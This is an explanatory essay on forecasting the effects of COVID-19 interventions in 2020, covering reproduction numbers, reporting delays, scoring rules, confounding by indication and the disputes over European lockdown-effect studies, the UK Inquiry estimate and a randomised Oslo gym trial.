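# Forecasting the effects of interventions under feedback: evidence from the COVID-19 pandemic and its use for AI policy

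## Epidemics, interventions and forecasters in 2020

Governments often want to know what will happen if they take a particular measure. This is hard to forecast because a measure is usually a response to the problem it is meant to change, and because people react to both the problem and the measure. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many forecasters faced such questions at once. In 2020 governments closed schools and businesses, ordered people to stay at home, lifted those orders and in many places imposed them again. Meanwhile, epidemiologists, amateur forecasters, modelling teams and traders made numerical forecasts of cases and deaths. Their record is also useful for AI policy, because governments considering fast measures on AI need to know what a measure would do before they take it.

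### How an epidemic grows

Epidemiologists summarise the spread of an infection with the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects. If R is 2, a hundred infected people infect two hundred, who infect four hundred. Cases grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. Its starting value, in a population with no immunity and no controls, is called the basic reproduction number, or R0. R falls as people become immune or meet fewer others.

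Chitwood, Russi and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020*, estimated how much the reproduction number, R, changed in the United States. On the day each state reported its first case, R ranged from 1.7 in Washington to 5.9 in New York, with a median of 3.4. From May to the end of the year, R stayed between 0.7 and 1.5 in every state. So for most of 2020, an error of a few tenths in R could lead a forecaster to predict growth when the epidemic was shrinking, or the reverse.

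The speed of an epidemic depends on both R and the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and the infections that this person causes. For COVID-19 the usual figure is about five days, as Tang, Musa and colleagues (2021) note in *Using Proper Mean Generation Intervals in Modeling of COVID-19*. If every generation interval had the same length T, then R = e^(rT), where r is the daily growth rate, and the number of new cases would double every ln(2)/r days. Both formulas appear in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a study of two mosquito-borne viruses. In *Inferring the effectiveness of government interventions against COVID-19*, Brauner, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) estimated an average R of 3.3 across 41 countries in the absence of any measures. With that R and a T of five days, r is 0.24 and cases double every 2.9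 days.

Cases in Europe grew at close to that rate. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, found that confirmed cases there doubled every three days on average before restrictions began, about twice as fast as the early estimates from China. By the same arithmetic, infections fall much more slowly, taking about 16 days to halve at an R of 0.8. At an R of 1.1, they take 36 days to double.

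The formula is a simplification, and in practice the same growth rate can correspond to a range of R values. From a growth rate of 0.25 a day, Pellis and colleagues estimated R0 at anywhere from 2 to 5, depending mostly on how much presymptomatic transmission they assumed.

### Late deaths and unreliable cases

Infections appear in the statistics only after a delay, because people feel ill some days after catching the virus and may then be tested or go to hospital. Pellis and colleagues found that the delay from infection to hospital was nine days or more nearly everywhere they studied, enough time for infections to double three times, an eightfold rise. The United Kingdom's figures are consistent with this. On 13 March 2020 the government told people with symptoms to isolate themselves, and confirmed cases kept growing at the same rate for the next nine days.

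Deaths come even later. *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality* uses 6 days from transmission to symptoms and another 18 days to death. *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections* gives a slightly shorter average of 20.6 days from transmission to death.

Suppose that 125 people in a region catch the virus today, that daily infections double every three days, and that 1 in 125 infected people dies, always 21 days after infection. Three weeks from now, the region records one death in a day, while 16,000 people catch the virus. If the government issues an order that day that stops the growth at once, daily deaths will still climb from 1 to 128 over the following three weeks, because the people who will die have already caught the virus. Someone who compared deaths before and after the order would wrongly conclude that it had failed badly.

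Case counts arrive sooner, but they depend on whom the health system tests. From 13 March the UK tested people with symptoms only if they needed hospital care. In the United States the first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, performed badly, and the agency had to run all the early tests itself (Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues, 2020, *The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices*). The resulting undercount was large and varied by country. *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections* used deaths to estimate infections on 25 March 2020 and got 11 times the reported number in Germany and 123 times in Great Britain. For the United States, *Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* estimated nine infections for every confirmed case by 18 April.

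Detecting a constant fraction of infections does little harm to an estimate of R, because the detected cases grow at the same rate as all infections. The estimate can be distorted when that fraction changes, as it did in 2020. Chitwood and colleagues estimate that doctors diagnosed about 13% of infections in a typical state in the spring, and that the national figure ran between 24% and 35% from September. If the share detected rises from 13% to 26% while 10,000 people a day catch the virus, the daily count doubles from 1,300 to 2,600 even though the epidemic isn't growing.

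In simulations by Pitzer and colleagues, an abrupt change in who qualified for a test temporarily distorted estimates of R by as much as a factor of two. The usual check is the share of tests that come back positive, but it is ambiguous because it also changes when laboratories simply run more tests, which does not distort the estimate. Delays in test results do distort the estimate, but they leave the share unchanged.

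Death counts are more reliable than case counts, though Chitwood and colleagues estimate that the United States missed some deaths too, with about 404,000 to the end of 2020 against 348,000 reported. These counting problems affect forecasters because a forecasting question needs a resolution, a decision under rules fixed beforehand about what the true answer was, and a published count is the convenient answer. Forecasting reported cases in 2020 therefore also meant forecasting testing policy.

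### The restrictions of 2020 and the loop

Before vaccines, governments relied on non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), measures that slow transmission without drugs. Brauner and colleagues grouped the main NPIs of spring 2020 into limits on gatherings (of 1,000, 100 or 10 people), closures of high-risk businesses such as bars and gyms, closures of most nonessential businesses, closures of schools and universities, and stay-at-home orders, which usually exempted shopping, exercise and some work. Stay-at-home orders nearly always came on top of the other measures, so it is hard to tell what the orders themselves added.

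In *A Global Panel Database of Pandemic Policies (Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker)*, Hale, Angrist and colleagues coded the policies of more than 180 countries day by day. They found that most governments went from light to heavy restrictions within about two weeks in mid-March, and that most of these did so before their tenth COVID-19 death. Local conditions therefore explain little of the timing of these first restrictions, and Hale and colleagues suspect that governments were watching one another.

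In the United States, stay-at-home orders varied by state. Between March and May 2020, 42 of the 56 states and territories (including the District of Columbia) issued mandatory orders, and 33 of those had downgraded the order to advice or ended it by the end of May (Moreland, Herlihy and colleagues, *Timing of State and Territorial COVID-19 Stay-at-Home Orders*, 2020). The British dates come from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), and Georgia's from the Georgia Governor's Office's *Governor Kemp's Executive Order 04.20.20.01* (2020).

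| Date in 2020 | Place | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–24 January | Hubei, China | Regional lockdown | Pellis and colleagues |
| 9 March | Italy | National lockdown, after 366 deaths | Pellis and colleagues |
| 16 March | United Kingdom | Advice on distancing and household quarantine | UK Covid-19 Inquiry |
| 19 March | California | First stay-at-home order by a US state | Moreland and colleagues |
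| 23 March | United Kingdom | Mandatory lockdown | UK Covid-19 Inquiry |
| 24 March | India | National lockdown, with 434 cases and no deaths | Pellis and colleagues |
| 24 April | Alaska | First US state to end its order | Moreland and colleagues |
| 24 April | Georgia | Gyms, barbers and salons may reopen | Georgia Governor's Office |
| 27 April | Georgia | Restaurants and theatres may reopen | Georgia Governor's Office |

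Governments later changed most of these decisions. Hale and colleagues report that by the end of December, about 80% of countries had relaxed their workplace restrictions, and 40% of all countries had then tightened them again.

Infections can rise and fall repeatedly because people and governments respond to them. When infections rise, people become afraid and governments issue stay-at-home orders. Both fear and orders reduce contact between people, which reduces infections. *Mobile device location data reveal human mobility response to state-level stay-at-home orders* found that in most US states, much of the move to staying at home came before the order. Once infections fall, people relax, the case for orders weakens, contacts resume and infections can rise again.

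The reopenings of Georgia and Tennessee show this feedback loop, since each governor based the decision on a reading of the epidemic that the decision would then affect. When Governor Brian Kemp announced Georgia's reopening on 20 April, he cited "favorable data", including fewer emergency-room visits for flu-like illness and a flattening of documented cases. *Georgia Beginning To Reopen Its Economy, Lifting Some Coronavirus-Crisis Limits* (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2020), published the same day, reported that the state's confirmed cases and deaths in the Johns Hopkins University data had been rising steadily for a month. Tennessee's governor justified his state's reopening with 17 days of single-digit increases in cases.

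Reporting delays make it harder to control an epidemic through feedback. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulated a government that adjusts its restrictions to the latest case counts. When the counts were 2 days old instead of 14, the simulated outbreak had 80% fewer cases, with slightly lighter restrictions on average.

### Forecasts and scenario projections

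In 2020, people used "forecast" loosely for both forecasts and scenario projections. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, while a scenario projection is a statement of what would happen if certain assumptions held, for instance that mask mandates stay in place until June, with no claim that they will hold. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) write in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* that scenario projections usually carry probabilities for the outcomes but none for the assumptions.

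A forecast is an average of scenario projections, weighted by the probability of each scenario. Suppose a modeller projects that hospitals in a state have a 60% chance of overflowing if the governor lifts an order and a 20% chance if the order stays. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the governor lifts the order, her forecast is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%. Every epidemic forecast therefore includes a forecast of policy, whether or not the forecaster has thought about it. One common shortcut is to assume that nothing changes. For example, one model in *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, by Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, held R constant from the day of the forecast onwards.

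Forecasts of COVID-19 mostly looked one to four weeks ahead, because behaviour and new variants made anything longer very uncertain, while scenario projections ran for months. Forecasts are also easier to check, because they can be compared directly with later data. A projection that misses may come from a bad model or from a good model whose assumptions did not come true, and the miss alone is not enough to tell which.

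A conditional forecast is intermediate between the two. The forecaster gives the probability of an outcome, such as a certain number of cases in Georgia, given that some condition turns out to hold, such as the state reopening. The forecast is scored only if the condition is met.

### Who made the forecasts

Four kinds of forecaster matter for the pandemic record. *Expert panels* are small groups of specialists who answer a survey. *Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) describes a panel of infectious-disease modellers who gave probabilities for reported cases, true infections and deaths from February to May 2020. Some of these probabilities were conditional on future public health measures.

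*Crowd platforms* such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are websites where anyone who signs up can forecast. Participants draw a probability curve or divide 100% among ranges of outcomes. They can revise their forecasts as news comes in, and they get a score once the outcome is known.

Modeling hubs collect predictions in a standard format from many research teams and combine them. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub began in April 2020 and eventually included more than 80 models. Some were statistical models that extended patterns in past data, and others simulated people moving from susceptible to infected to recovered. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, a sister project for scenario projections, followed in December 2020.

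In a *prediction market*, traders use real or play money to buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 30 cents, observers read the price as a 30% chance of the event. Researchers had run such markets on swine flu, seasonal flu and dengue before 2020.

### Combining and scoring forecasts

The simplest way for a panel or hub to combine many forecasts into one is the linear pool, which averages the forecasters' probabilities. If one expert gives an event a 20% chance and another gives it 60%, the pooled probability is 40%. For a quantity such as next month's deaths, the pool averages the experts' full probability distributions.

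Suppose one expert is nearly sure that deaths will fall between 900 and 1,100, and another is nearly sure of 1,900 to 2,100. The linear pool, which averages their probabilities, puts about half the probability in each range. Averaging the end points instead gives 1,400 to 1,600, a range that both experts think almost impossible. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* that the linear pool suits forecasters who hold different hypotheses about the world, while averaging end points suits forecasters who are all making noisy guesses at the same distribution.

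Ranges like these are prediction intervals. A 95% prediction interval should contain the eventual outcome 95% of the time. Coverage is the share of intervals, over many forecasts, that do contain the outcome. A forecaster can get high coverage without providing any information by always giving an interval from zero to the whole population.

Scoring rules deal with this by penalizing wide intervals as well as misses. The interval score, in which lower is better, is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. If there are 1,150 deaths, a forecast of 900 to 1,100 scores 200 + 40 × 50 = 2,200, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 scores 400, and a forecast of 0 to 5,000 scores 5,000.

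The interval score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes. Many natural-looking rules lack this property. For example, she might privately give a 70% chance to "yes" on a yes-or-no question. If the penalty is the distance between her stated probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no), her expected penalty is 0.42 if she reports 70% and only 0.30 if she reports 100%, so she does better by exaggerating. The Brier score squares the distance, which makes her expected penalty 0.21 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. The CDC evaluated the hub's forecasts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths with the weighted interval score, a proper rule that combines the interval scores of several intervals with the error of the median.

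## Why a forecast given a policy is not a forecast of the policy's effect

A conditional forecast of deaths "if the government locks down" usually differs from a forecast of the lockdown's effect, because governments tend to lock down when they have seen something alarming. News of a coming lockdown should therefore make a forecaster think the outbreak is worse, whatever the lockdown then does about it.

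The conditional forecast P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome Y in situations where X happens. P(Y | do(X)), a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced, is the probability of Y if someone makes X happen regardless of the situation. The effect of an intervention is the difference between P(Y | do(X)) and P(Y | do(not X)), with everything before the decision the same. The difference between P(Y | X) and P(Y | not X) can have a different size or even the opposite sign.

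### Severe and mild outbreaks

Suppose that an outbreak is severe or mild with equal chance. Without a lockdown, a severe outbreak kills 1,000 people and a mild one kills 200, and a lockdown halves either figure. The government has a fair idea of which kind it faces, and it locks down in 90% of severe outbreaks and 10% of mild ones. A thousand such outbreaks would look like this:

| | Lockdown | No lockdown |
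|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 outbreaks, 500 deaths each | 50 outbreaks, 1,000 deaths each |
| Mild | 50 outbreaks, 100 deaths each | 450 outbreaks, 200 deaths each |
| Average deaths | 460 | 280 |

Expected deaths are 460 given lockdown (0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 100) and 280 given no lockdown (0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 200). Anyone who took the difference as the effect of lockdown would conclude that it causes 180 additional deaths.

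Half of the outbreaks are severe, so if the government instead locked down in all 1,000, deaths would average 0.5 × 500 + 0.5 × 100 = 300 per outbreak. If it never locked down, they would average 600. A lockdown therefore saves 300 lives on average, and comparing 460 with 280 gives the wrong sign. The outbreaks that received a lockdown would have averaged 920 deaths without one, 640 more than the others. Lockdowns prevented an average of 460 deaths in those outbreaks, which left a difference of 180.

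Epidemiologists call this distortion confounding by indication. The name comes from medicine. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, so patients on those drugs die more often even if the drugs work.

A good forecaster will not correct for this selection effect, because she scores better by leaving it in. Suppose a platform asks for deaths given lockdown and penalises forecasters by the square of their error. Someone who always answers 460 has an average penalty of 14,400, while someone who always answers 300, the true average if every outbreak got a lockdown, has an average penalty of 40,000. The answer 460 is correct for the question asked, but a minister would be making a mistake if he compared it with 280, the forecast given no lockdown, and decided against a lockdown on that basis.

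To recover the effect, one compares like with like. Among severe outbreaks, deaths are 500 with a lockdown and 1,000 without. Among mild ones they are 100 and 200. Averaging these figures over all outbreaks, half severe and half mild, gives 300 and 600. In symbols, with z standing for severity:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z | X)

The formulas differ only in how they weight outbreak severity. The conditional forecast uses the proportions among outbreaks that got a lockdown (90% severe), while the effect calculation uses the proportions among all outbreaks (50% severe).

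The two quantities are therefore equal when the decision reveals nothing about severity. If the government decided by tossing a coin, deaths would average 300 with a lockdown and 600 without one. The quantities are also equal for a forecaster who already knows that the outbreak is severe, since she would forecast 500 deaths with a lockdown and 1,000 without one, whichever quantity she was estimating. In general, she needs to know everything that affects both the government's decision and the number of deaths. Traders in prediction markets often know less than the government does, so market prices can contain the same error, which is called decision selection bias.

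Even with partial knowledge of an outbreak's severity, the forecaster can still wrongly conclude that lockdowns increase deaths. Suppose she sees a report that correctly labels the outbreak severe or mild 80% of the time, while the government acts on the true severity. If she compares outbreaks with the same label and then averages over the two labels, she gets 433 deaths with a lockdown and 334 without. Case counts in spring 2020 were a similarly imperfect label because they missed most infections.

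### When one decision feeds the next

In 2020, April's case counts influenced that month's decisions about restrictions, but they were also partly a result of March's decisions. Because of this feedback, the usual method of comparing places with similar case counts can't measure the full effect of the restrictions.

Suppose that half of a large set of regions, chosen by lot, lock down in March. In April, cases are high in 20% of the regions that locked down and in 80% of those that did not. Each region then decides again, and 90% of those with high cases lock down, against 10% of those with low cases. From then on, a region with high cases has 1,000 deaths and a region with low cases has 200, and an April lockdown halves either figure. March's lockdown matters only through its effect on April's cases. The true averages are:

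| Policy imposed on every region | Calculation | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown in both months | 0.2 × 500 + 0.8 × 100 | 180 |
| March only | 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 200 | 360 |
| April only | 0.8 × 500 + 0.2 × 100 | 420 |
| Neither | 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 200 | 840 |

Regions that locked down twice have 377 deaths and regions that never did have 446. Comparing them makes the lockdowns seem to save 69 lives, when they save 660.

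Adjusting for April's cases solves only half of this problem. Among regions with high April cases and an April lockdown, deaths are 500 whether or not the region locked down in March. Deaths don't depend on the March lockdown in any other group either, so its estimated effect after adjustment is zero, though on its own it cuts deaths from 840 to 360. The adjustment removes this effect because the March lockdown worked by reducing April's cases. Without the adjustment, however, April's cases confound the estimated effect of the April lockdown.

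Unrecorded causes can add a further error. Some regions may have crowded housing, which raises both cases and later deaths. If a region locked down in March and still has high cases in April, crowding is a likely explanation. A region that did nothing in March could have high cases without crowding. Among regions with the same April cases, those that locked down would therefore tend to be more crowded and have more later deaths, which would make the March lockdown look harmful. Statisticians call the whole problem time-varying confounding.

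The epidemiologist James Robins published a solution in 1986. His method works forward through time instead of adjusting for everything at once. For the policy "lockdown in both months", the analyst first finds how often cases are high in April after a March lockdown (20%). She then finds how many people die with an April lockdown when cases are high (500) and when they are low (100), and averages the two, weighting them by 20% and 80%. This gives 180 deaths, the right answer. The method works because the analyst uses April's cases to predict deaths after April's decision, but still counts the effect of March's decision on those cases.

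A later version gives the same number by reweighting the regions. Of 1,000 regions that locked down in March, 200 have high cases in April and 180 of those lock down again, while 800 have low cases and 80 of those lock down again. High-case regions therefore make up 180 of the 260 that locked down twice, but only 200 of the original 1,000. To correct for this, the analyst weights each region by one divided by the probability that a region with its history would make the same decision. The 180 high-case regions count as 180 ÷ 0.9 = 200, and the 80 low-case regions count as 80 ÷ 0.1 = 800. The weighted average of deaths is (200 × 500 + 800 × 100) ÷ 1,000 = 180.

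Both versions have two requirements that the data from spring 2020 met poorly. They need a record of everything that influenced the decisions and also affected deaths, and they need regions with the same history to have made different decisions. If every high-case region locks down, the data contain no high-case region without a lockdown for comparison.

### One model of eleven countries

Hale and colleagues found that the timing of the first restrictions depended little on local conditions, so simple confounding by indication was probably weaker in March 2020 than later in the year. But closures, orders and public alarm arrived almost together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

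The best-known attempt is *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), by Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues at Imperial College London. They modelled deaths in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020, worked backwards from deaths to infections and from infections to R, and related R to five measures: encouragement of social distancing, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events and lockdown. They assumed each measure had the same proportional effect on R in every country, except that the last measure a country introduced could have an effect specific to that country.

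"Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe" estimated that R fell by 82%, from an average of 3.8 to 0.66, and that lockdown alone reduced it by 81% (95% interval 75% to 87%). The other measures were introduced too close together to separate their effects. By comparing the fitted epidemic with one in which R stayed at its starting value, the paper estimated that the measures had averted 3.1 million deaths.

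The model's causal conclusions depend mostly on the assumption that R can change only on a day when a government introduces a measure. If people stayed home in the week before a lockdown because the news frightened them, the model attributes the fall in R to some measure, usually the nearest one. The same assumption shapes the estimate of what would have happened without any measures, since R then never falls through caution. The 11 countries have about 375 million people, so 3.1 million deaths is about one person in 120 within a few months. People would surely have changed their behaviour long before that. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that R would have fallen without government action, making their no-intervention figure too high, though they also noted that they had left out the extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals. Their interval of 2.8 to 3.5 million covers uncertainty within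 the model but not the chance that the assumption about R is wrong.

*Nature* published the paper in June 2020. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian state used it in a legal case, despite the caveat, to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary also titled *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, objected that R also falls without intervention, as people become immune or voluntarily change their behaviour. Immunity explains little of the fall that spring. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that only 3.2% to 4.0% of people had caught the virus by 4 May, which would lower R by about 4%, and a large antibody survey in Spain closely matched their estimate for that country. The objection about voluntary behaviour is much harder to dismiss.

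### The dispute over Sweden

Sweden was the only one of the 11 countries without a lockdown, and its R also fell below 1. Soltesz, Gustafsson and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*, reran the original code and found that the model attributed a 71% cut in R to Sweden's ban on public events, but a cut of less than 2% to the same ban in the other ten countries. The estimates could differ this much because the model allowed the last measure in each country to have its own local effect, and the ban was Sweden's last measure.

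Soltesz and colleagues then tried other plausible dates for the Swedish measures. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March, and either could count as the ban on public events. It moved secondary schools and universities to online teaching but kept younger children in class, which may or may not count as a school closure. Each choice changed which measure came last, and each time the model attributed most of the drop in R to the last measure. They suspected that the long delay from infection to death blurred the deaths data too much to show more than that R had dropped by about the time the last measure came in. They also pointed out that such a model is no use for forecasting, since nobody knows at the time whether the latest measure will be the last.

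In a reply published alongside Soltesz and colleagues' paper, the Imperial team conceded that they should have been clearer about how large a special effect their model needed for Sweden. They also accepted that data from a single country cannot separate the effects of the measures. In the UK, for example, lockdown and the ban on public events began together, so a larger estimated effect for one means a smaller estimate for the other. But they maintained that lockdown stood out when countries were considered together. The estimated probability that it was the most effective measure was 76% in the version of the model that Soltesz and colleagues preferred for comparison, 96% when the Imperial team fitted each country separately and averaged the results, and 100% in a version that let the effect of every measure vary by country.

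They also tested their model on simulated epidemics. They kept the real dates of the measures, gave one measure an effect of 59% and the rest 5%, and added an unrecorded influence that cut R by 27% on average, to represent things like spontaneous caution. The model recovered the effects they had put in. But they started the unrecorded influence on a random date in each country, whereas real caution rose in the same days as the measures, in response to the same news. The model would wrongly attribute the effect of such caution to the measures. So the test shows that the model can find a strong signal, but not that it can separate the effects of the measures from those of voluntary changes in behaviour.

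The probabilities in the reply also address a narrower question than the public debate did. They rank lockdown against four other government measures, but they don't show whether R would have fallen below 1 under lighter measures. Sweden's experience suggests that in some places it could have.

### Separating the measures

More countries give more variation to work with. Brauner and colleagues used cases as well as deaths from their 41 countries between 22 January and 30 May 2020. For any two of their measures, the data contained an average of 504 country-days with one in force and not the other. Two researchers recorded the dates of the measures independently and then reconciled them. Brauner and colleagues estimated these cuts in R:

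| Measure | Cut in R | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gatherings limited to 1,000 people | 23% | 0 to 40% |
| Gatherings limited to 100 | 34% | 12 to 52% |
| Gatherings limited to 10 | 42% | 17 to 60% |
| Some high-risk businesses closed | 18% | −8 to 40% |
| Most nonessential businesses closed | 27% | −3 to 49% |
| Schools and universities closed | 38% | 16 to 54% |
| Stay-at-home order, on top of the rest | 13% | −5 to 31% |

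Their average R without any measures is 3.3. The effects multiply, so closing schools and universities, limiting gatherings to 10 people and closing high-risk businesses bring R down to 3.3 × 0.62 × 0.58 × 0.82 = 0.97, just below 1, without a stay-at-home order.

Brauner and colleagues estimate that all the measures together cut R by 77%, close to the 82% of Flaxman and colleagues. But they attribute a 13% reduction to lockdown, against 81% in Flaxman and colleagues. Much of this gap comes from how the two teams define lockdown. Brauner and colleagues count only what a stay-at-home order added once the other measures were in place, whereas the "lockdown" of Flaxman and colleagues includes several of those other measures. *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 in Europe* found that stay-at-home orders had no additional effect beyond closures and bans on gatherings. A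 ten-country study quoted in *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021) compared eight countries with Sweden and South Korea, which had no mandatory stay-at-home orders or business closures. It found no clear extra benefit from the stricter measures in any of the eight. That design assumes the stricter countries would have fared like Sweden or South Korea under lighter rules, which is doubtful because countries did not choose their rules at random.

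None of this gives P(Y | do(X)) without an assumption about behaviour. Brauner and colleagues write that R may have fallen because people changed their behaviour voluntarily, and that closing schools may have worked partly by showing people that the danger was serious. They also warn against using their estimates to predict what happens when a measure ends. Their data for each country stop when it first lifted a measure, and schools may reopen with smaller classes than they had before closing.

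Some of the same researchers tested how much such estimates depend on the model. In *How Robust are the Estimated Effects of Nonpharmaceutical Interventions against COVID-19?*, Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2020) built eight models, including one like that of Flaxman and colleagues, and ran them under more than 600 conditions. They left out countries one at a time, varied the assumed delays and generation interval, and tried to predict the epidemics of six countries whose data had not been used to fit the models. To simulate an unrecorded influence, they removed each known measure in turn and checked whether the models attributed its effect to the remaining measures.

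Models that let transmission vary at random from day to day predicted better, and their estimates changed less when a measure was left out. The model of Flaxman and colleagues had no such variation, so Sharma and colleagues dropped it from the later tests. In the remaining models, closing schools and universities together consistently had one of the largest effects, and stay-at-home orders one of the smallest. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on the number of new infections* applied another team's model to Brauner and colleagues' data and found smaller effects, ranked in nearly the same order.

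Sharma and colleagues also worked out what these numbers measure. In one simplified version of their model, the estimated effect of a measure comes from a ratio:

average R while the measure was in force ÷ average R that the model predicts for the same days without it

If R averaged 0.80 on the days with a stay-at-home order, and the model predicts an average of 0.92 for those days from the other measures alone (both geometric means), the ratio is 0.87 and the order's estimated effect is a 13% reduction in R. The 0.92 is a counterfactual that assumes only the recorded measures had changed since the start of the epidemic. If people had already become more careful, R without the order would have been lower than 0.92, and the order's real effect would be smaller.

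Whether this happens depends on timing. An unrecorded influence that begins at an unrelated time ends up as noise, and one that was there from the start becomes part of the country's initial R. An influence is confused with a measure's effect only if its timing follows the measure's, as voluntary caution did in March 2020. Sharma and colleagues say their models would give causal effects if there were no such influences, and they advise policymakers not to treat the estimates as causal. All the models they compared share this weakness, so agreement among them is good evidence that the results do not depend on the assumed delays or the choice of countries, but only weak evidence that unrecorded changes in behaviour did not bias them. Hiding a measure from the models is a useful test, but it only shows how the estimates respond to influences about as strong as the measures and about as closely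 tied to their timing.

### How strong the published evaluations were

*Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* (Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the evaluations of COVID-19 policies that had passed peer review by 26 November 2020. It found 36, 23 of them on stay-at-home orders. Three reviewers read each study separately and then agreed on a verdict.

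They set nine studies aside at once because the design could not work. Eight of these compared outcomes before and after a policy with nothing else to compare against, and one compared places at a single point in time. The remaining 27 either extended the earlier trend forward and took the gap as the policy's effect, or compared the change in places that adopted a policy with the change in places that did not. The reviewers put four questions to each:

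| Question | Passed, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Does the study plot the outcome over time? | 20 |
| Does it justify the shape of the trend without the policy? | 5 |
| Does it allow a sensible delay before the policy shows results? | 19 |
| Does it deal with other things that changed at the same time? | 3 |

Only one study passed on all four, and the reviewers judged four of the original 36 suitable for finding a policy's effect.

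In an epidemic, the estimated effect of a policy can depend heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. Suppose weekly cases rise from 200 to 400, a government acts, and there are 700 cases the next week. If cases would otherwise have grown in a straight line, there would have been 600, so the policy seems to have caused 100 cases. If they would have grown exponentially, there would have been 800, so the policy seems to have prevented 100.

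The low score on simultaneous changes reflects how much changed at once in March 2020, which was also a problem for the larger models. *Study Designs to Assess Real-World Interventions to Prevent COVID-19* lists unmeasured confounding, other policy changes and trends over time as the main threats to such studies. Haber and colleagues blamed the circumstances more than the researchers, and suggested that firm evidence on a particular policy would often be impossible to get. Their questions set only a minimum standard and did not check the quality of the data or the statistics, so a study could pass and still be wrong.

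### A lockdown one week earlier

Five years later, the largest official review of the British response relied on an estimate of this kind. In November 2025 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020, instead of 23 March, would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by about 23,000. *Government failures in early pandemic response cost 23,000 lives, inquiry finds* (Tanner, 2025) reports this as a 48% cut in first-wave deaths. Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London produced the estimate through modelling, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. Ferguson also co-wrote the 11-country study.

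This is a counterfactual question, about a choice that the government did not make, so no later data can settle it. If infections had kept doubling every three days from 16 to 23 March, they would have grown about fivefold in the week, and an earlier lockdown would have prevented roughly 80% of the deaths. An estimate of 48% suggests that infections in the model were already growing much more slowly that week, presumably because of the advice that the government issued on 16 March and people's own caution. An earlier lockdown would have saved more lives than estimated if the actual slowdown was smaller than in the model, and fewer if people would have been less willing to obey an order on 16 March, when there were fewer deaths in the news.

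According to GB News, the Oxford academics Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argued that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as historical fact. The Inquiry did attribute the number to modelling, but the critics are right to the extent that its announcement gave no range and newspapers reported "23,000 lives" without the attribution. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) objected that the Inquiry had ignored peer-reviewed research on whether lockdowns reduced mortality. This objection is weaker, at least for the early research, because few of the peer-reviewed studies met Haber and colleagues' criteria.

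The Inquiry's broader claim, that acting sooner would have saved lives, is better supported than the estimate of how many. When infections are growing, stopping the growth a week earlier prevents deaths, but the number depends on the growth rate in that week, which is hard to measure afterwards.

### A randomised test in Oslo gyms

Random assignment removes confounding by indication, because who gets the measure doesn't depend on how bad things are. For a randomised measure, P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)) are the same by design. Researchers in Norway ran a randomised test of one small measure while the restrictions were still in force.

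Norway closed all its gyms on 12 March 2020. In late May, five gyms in Oslo reopened for a trial, with members keeping one metre apart, or two during hard exercise. Helsingen, Løberg and colleagues (2021), in *Covid-19 transmission in fitness centers in Norway*, randomly assigned 1,896 members to have access and 1,868 to have none. No participant was over 65 or had a condition that raised the risk of severe illness. About 82% of those with access trained at least once over three weeks, and 38.5% at least six times.

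After two weeks, 3,016 people returned a swab, and one tested positive. This person had access to the gym but had not used it before the day of the test, and had colleagues who had recently tested positive. Nobody in either group went to hospital with COVID-19. The researchers had decided beforehand to count access as acceptably safe if it raised the infection rate by less than one percentage point. The estimated difference was 0.05 points, with an upper limit of 0.16, well inside that margin.

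The margin of one percentage point was wide, though. Helsingen and colleagues had planned for about 1% of each group to test positive, but in the first two weeks of the trial Oslo recorded only 105 new cases among 690,000 people, or 0.015%. At that rate, the expected number of detected cases in the whole trial was about half a case. A rise of one percentage point would have been more than 60 times the city's recorded rate, so the trial could rule out a very large increase in risk but could not show whether gyms doubled it.

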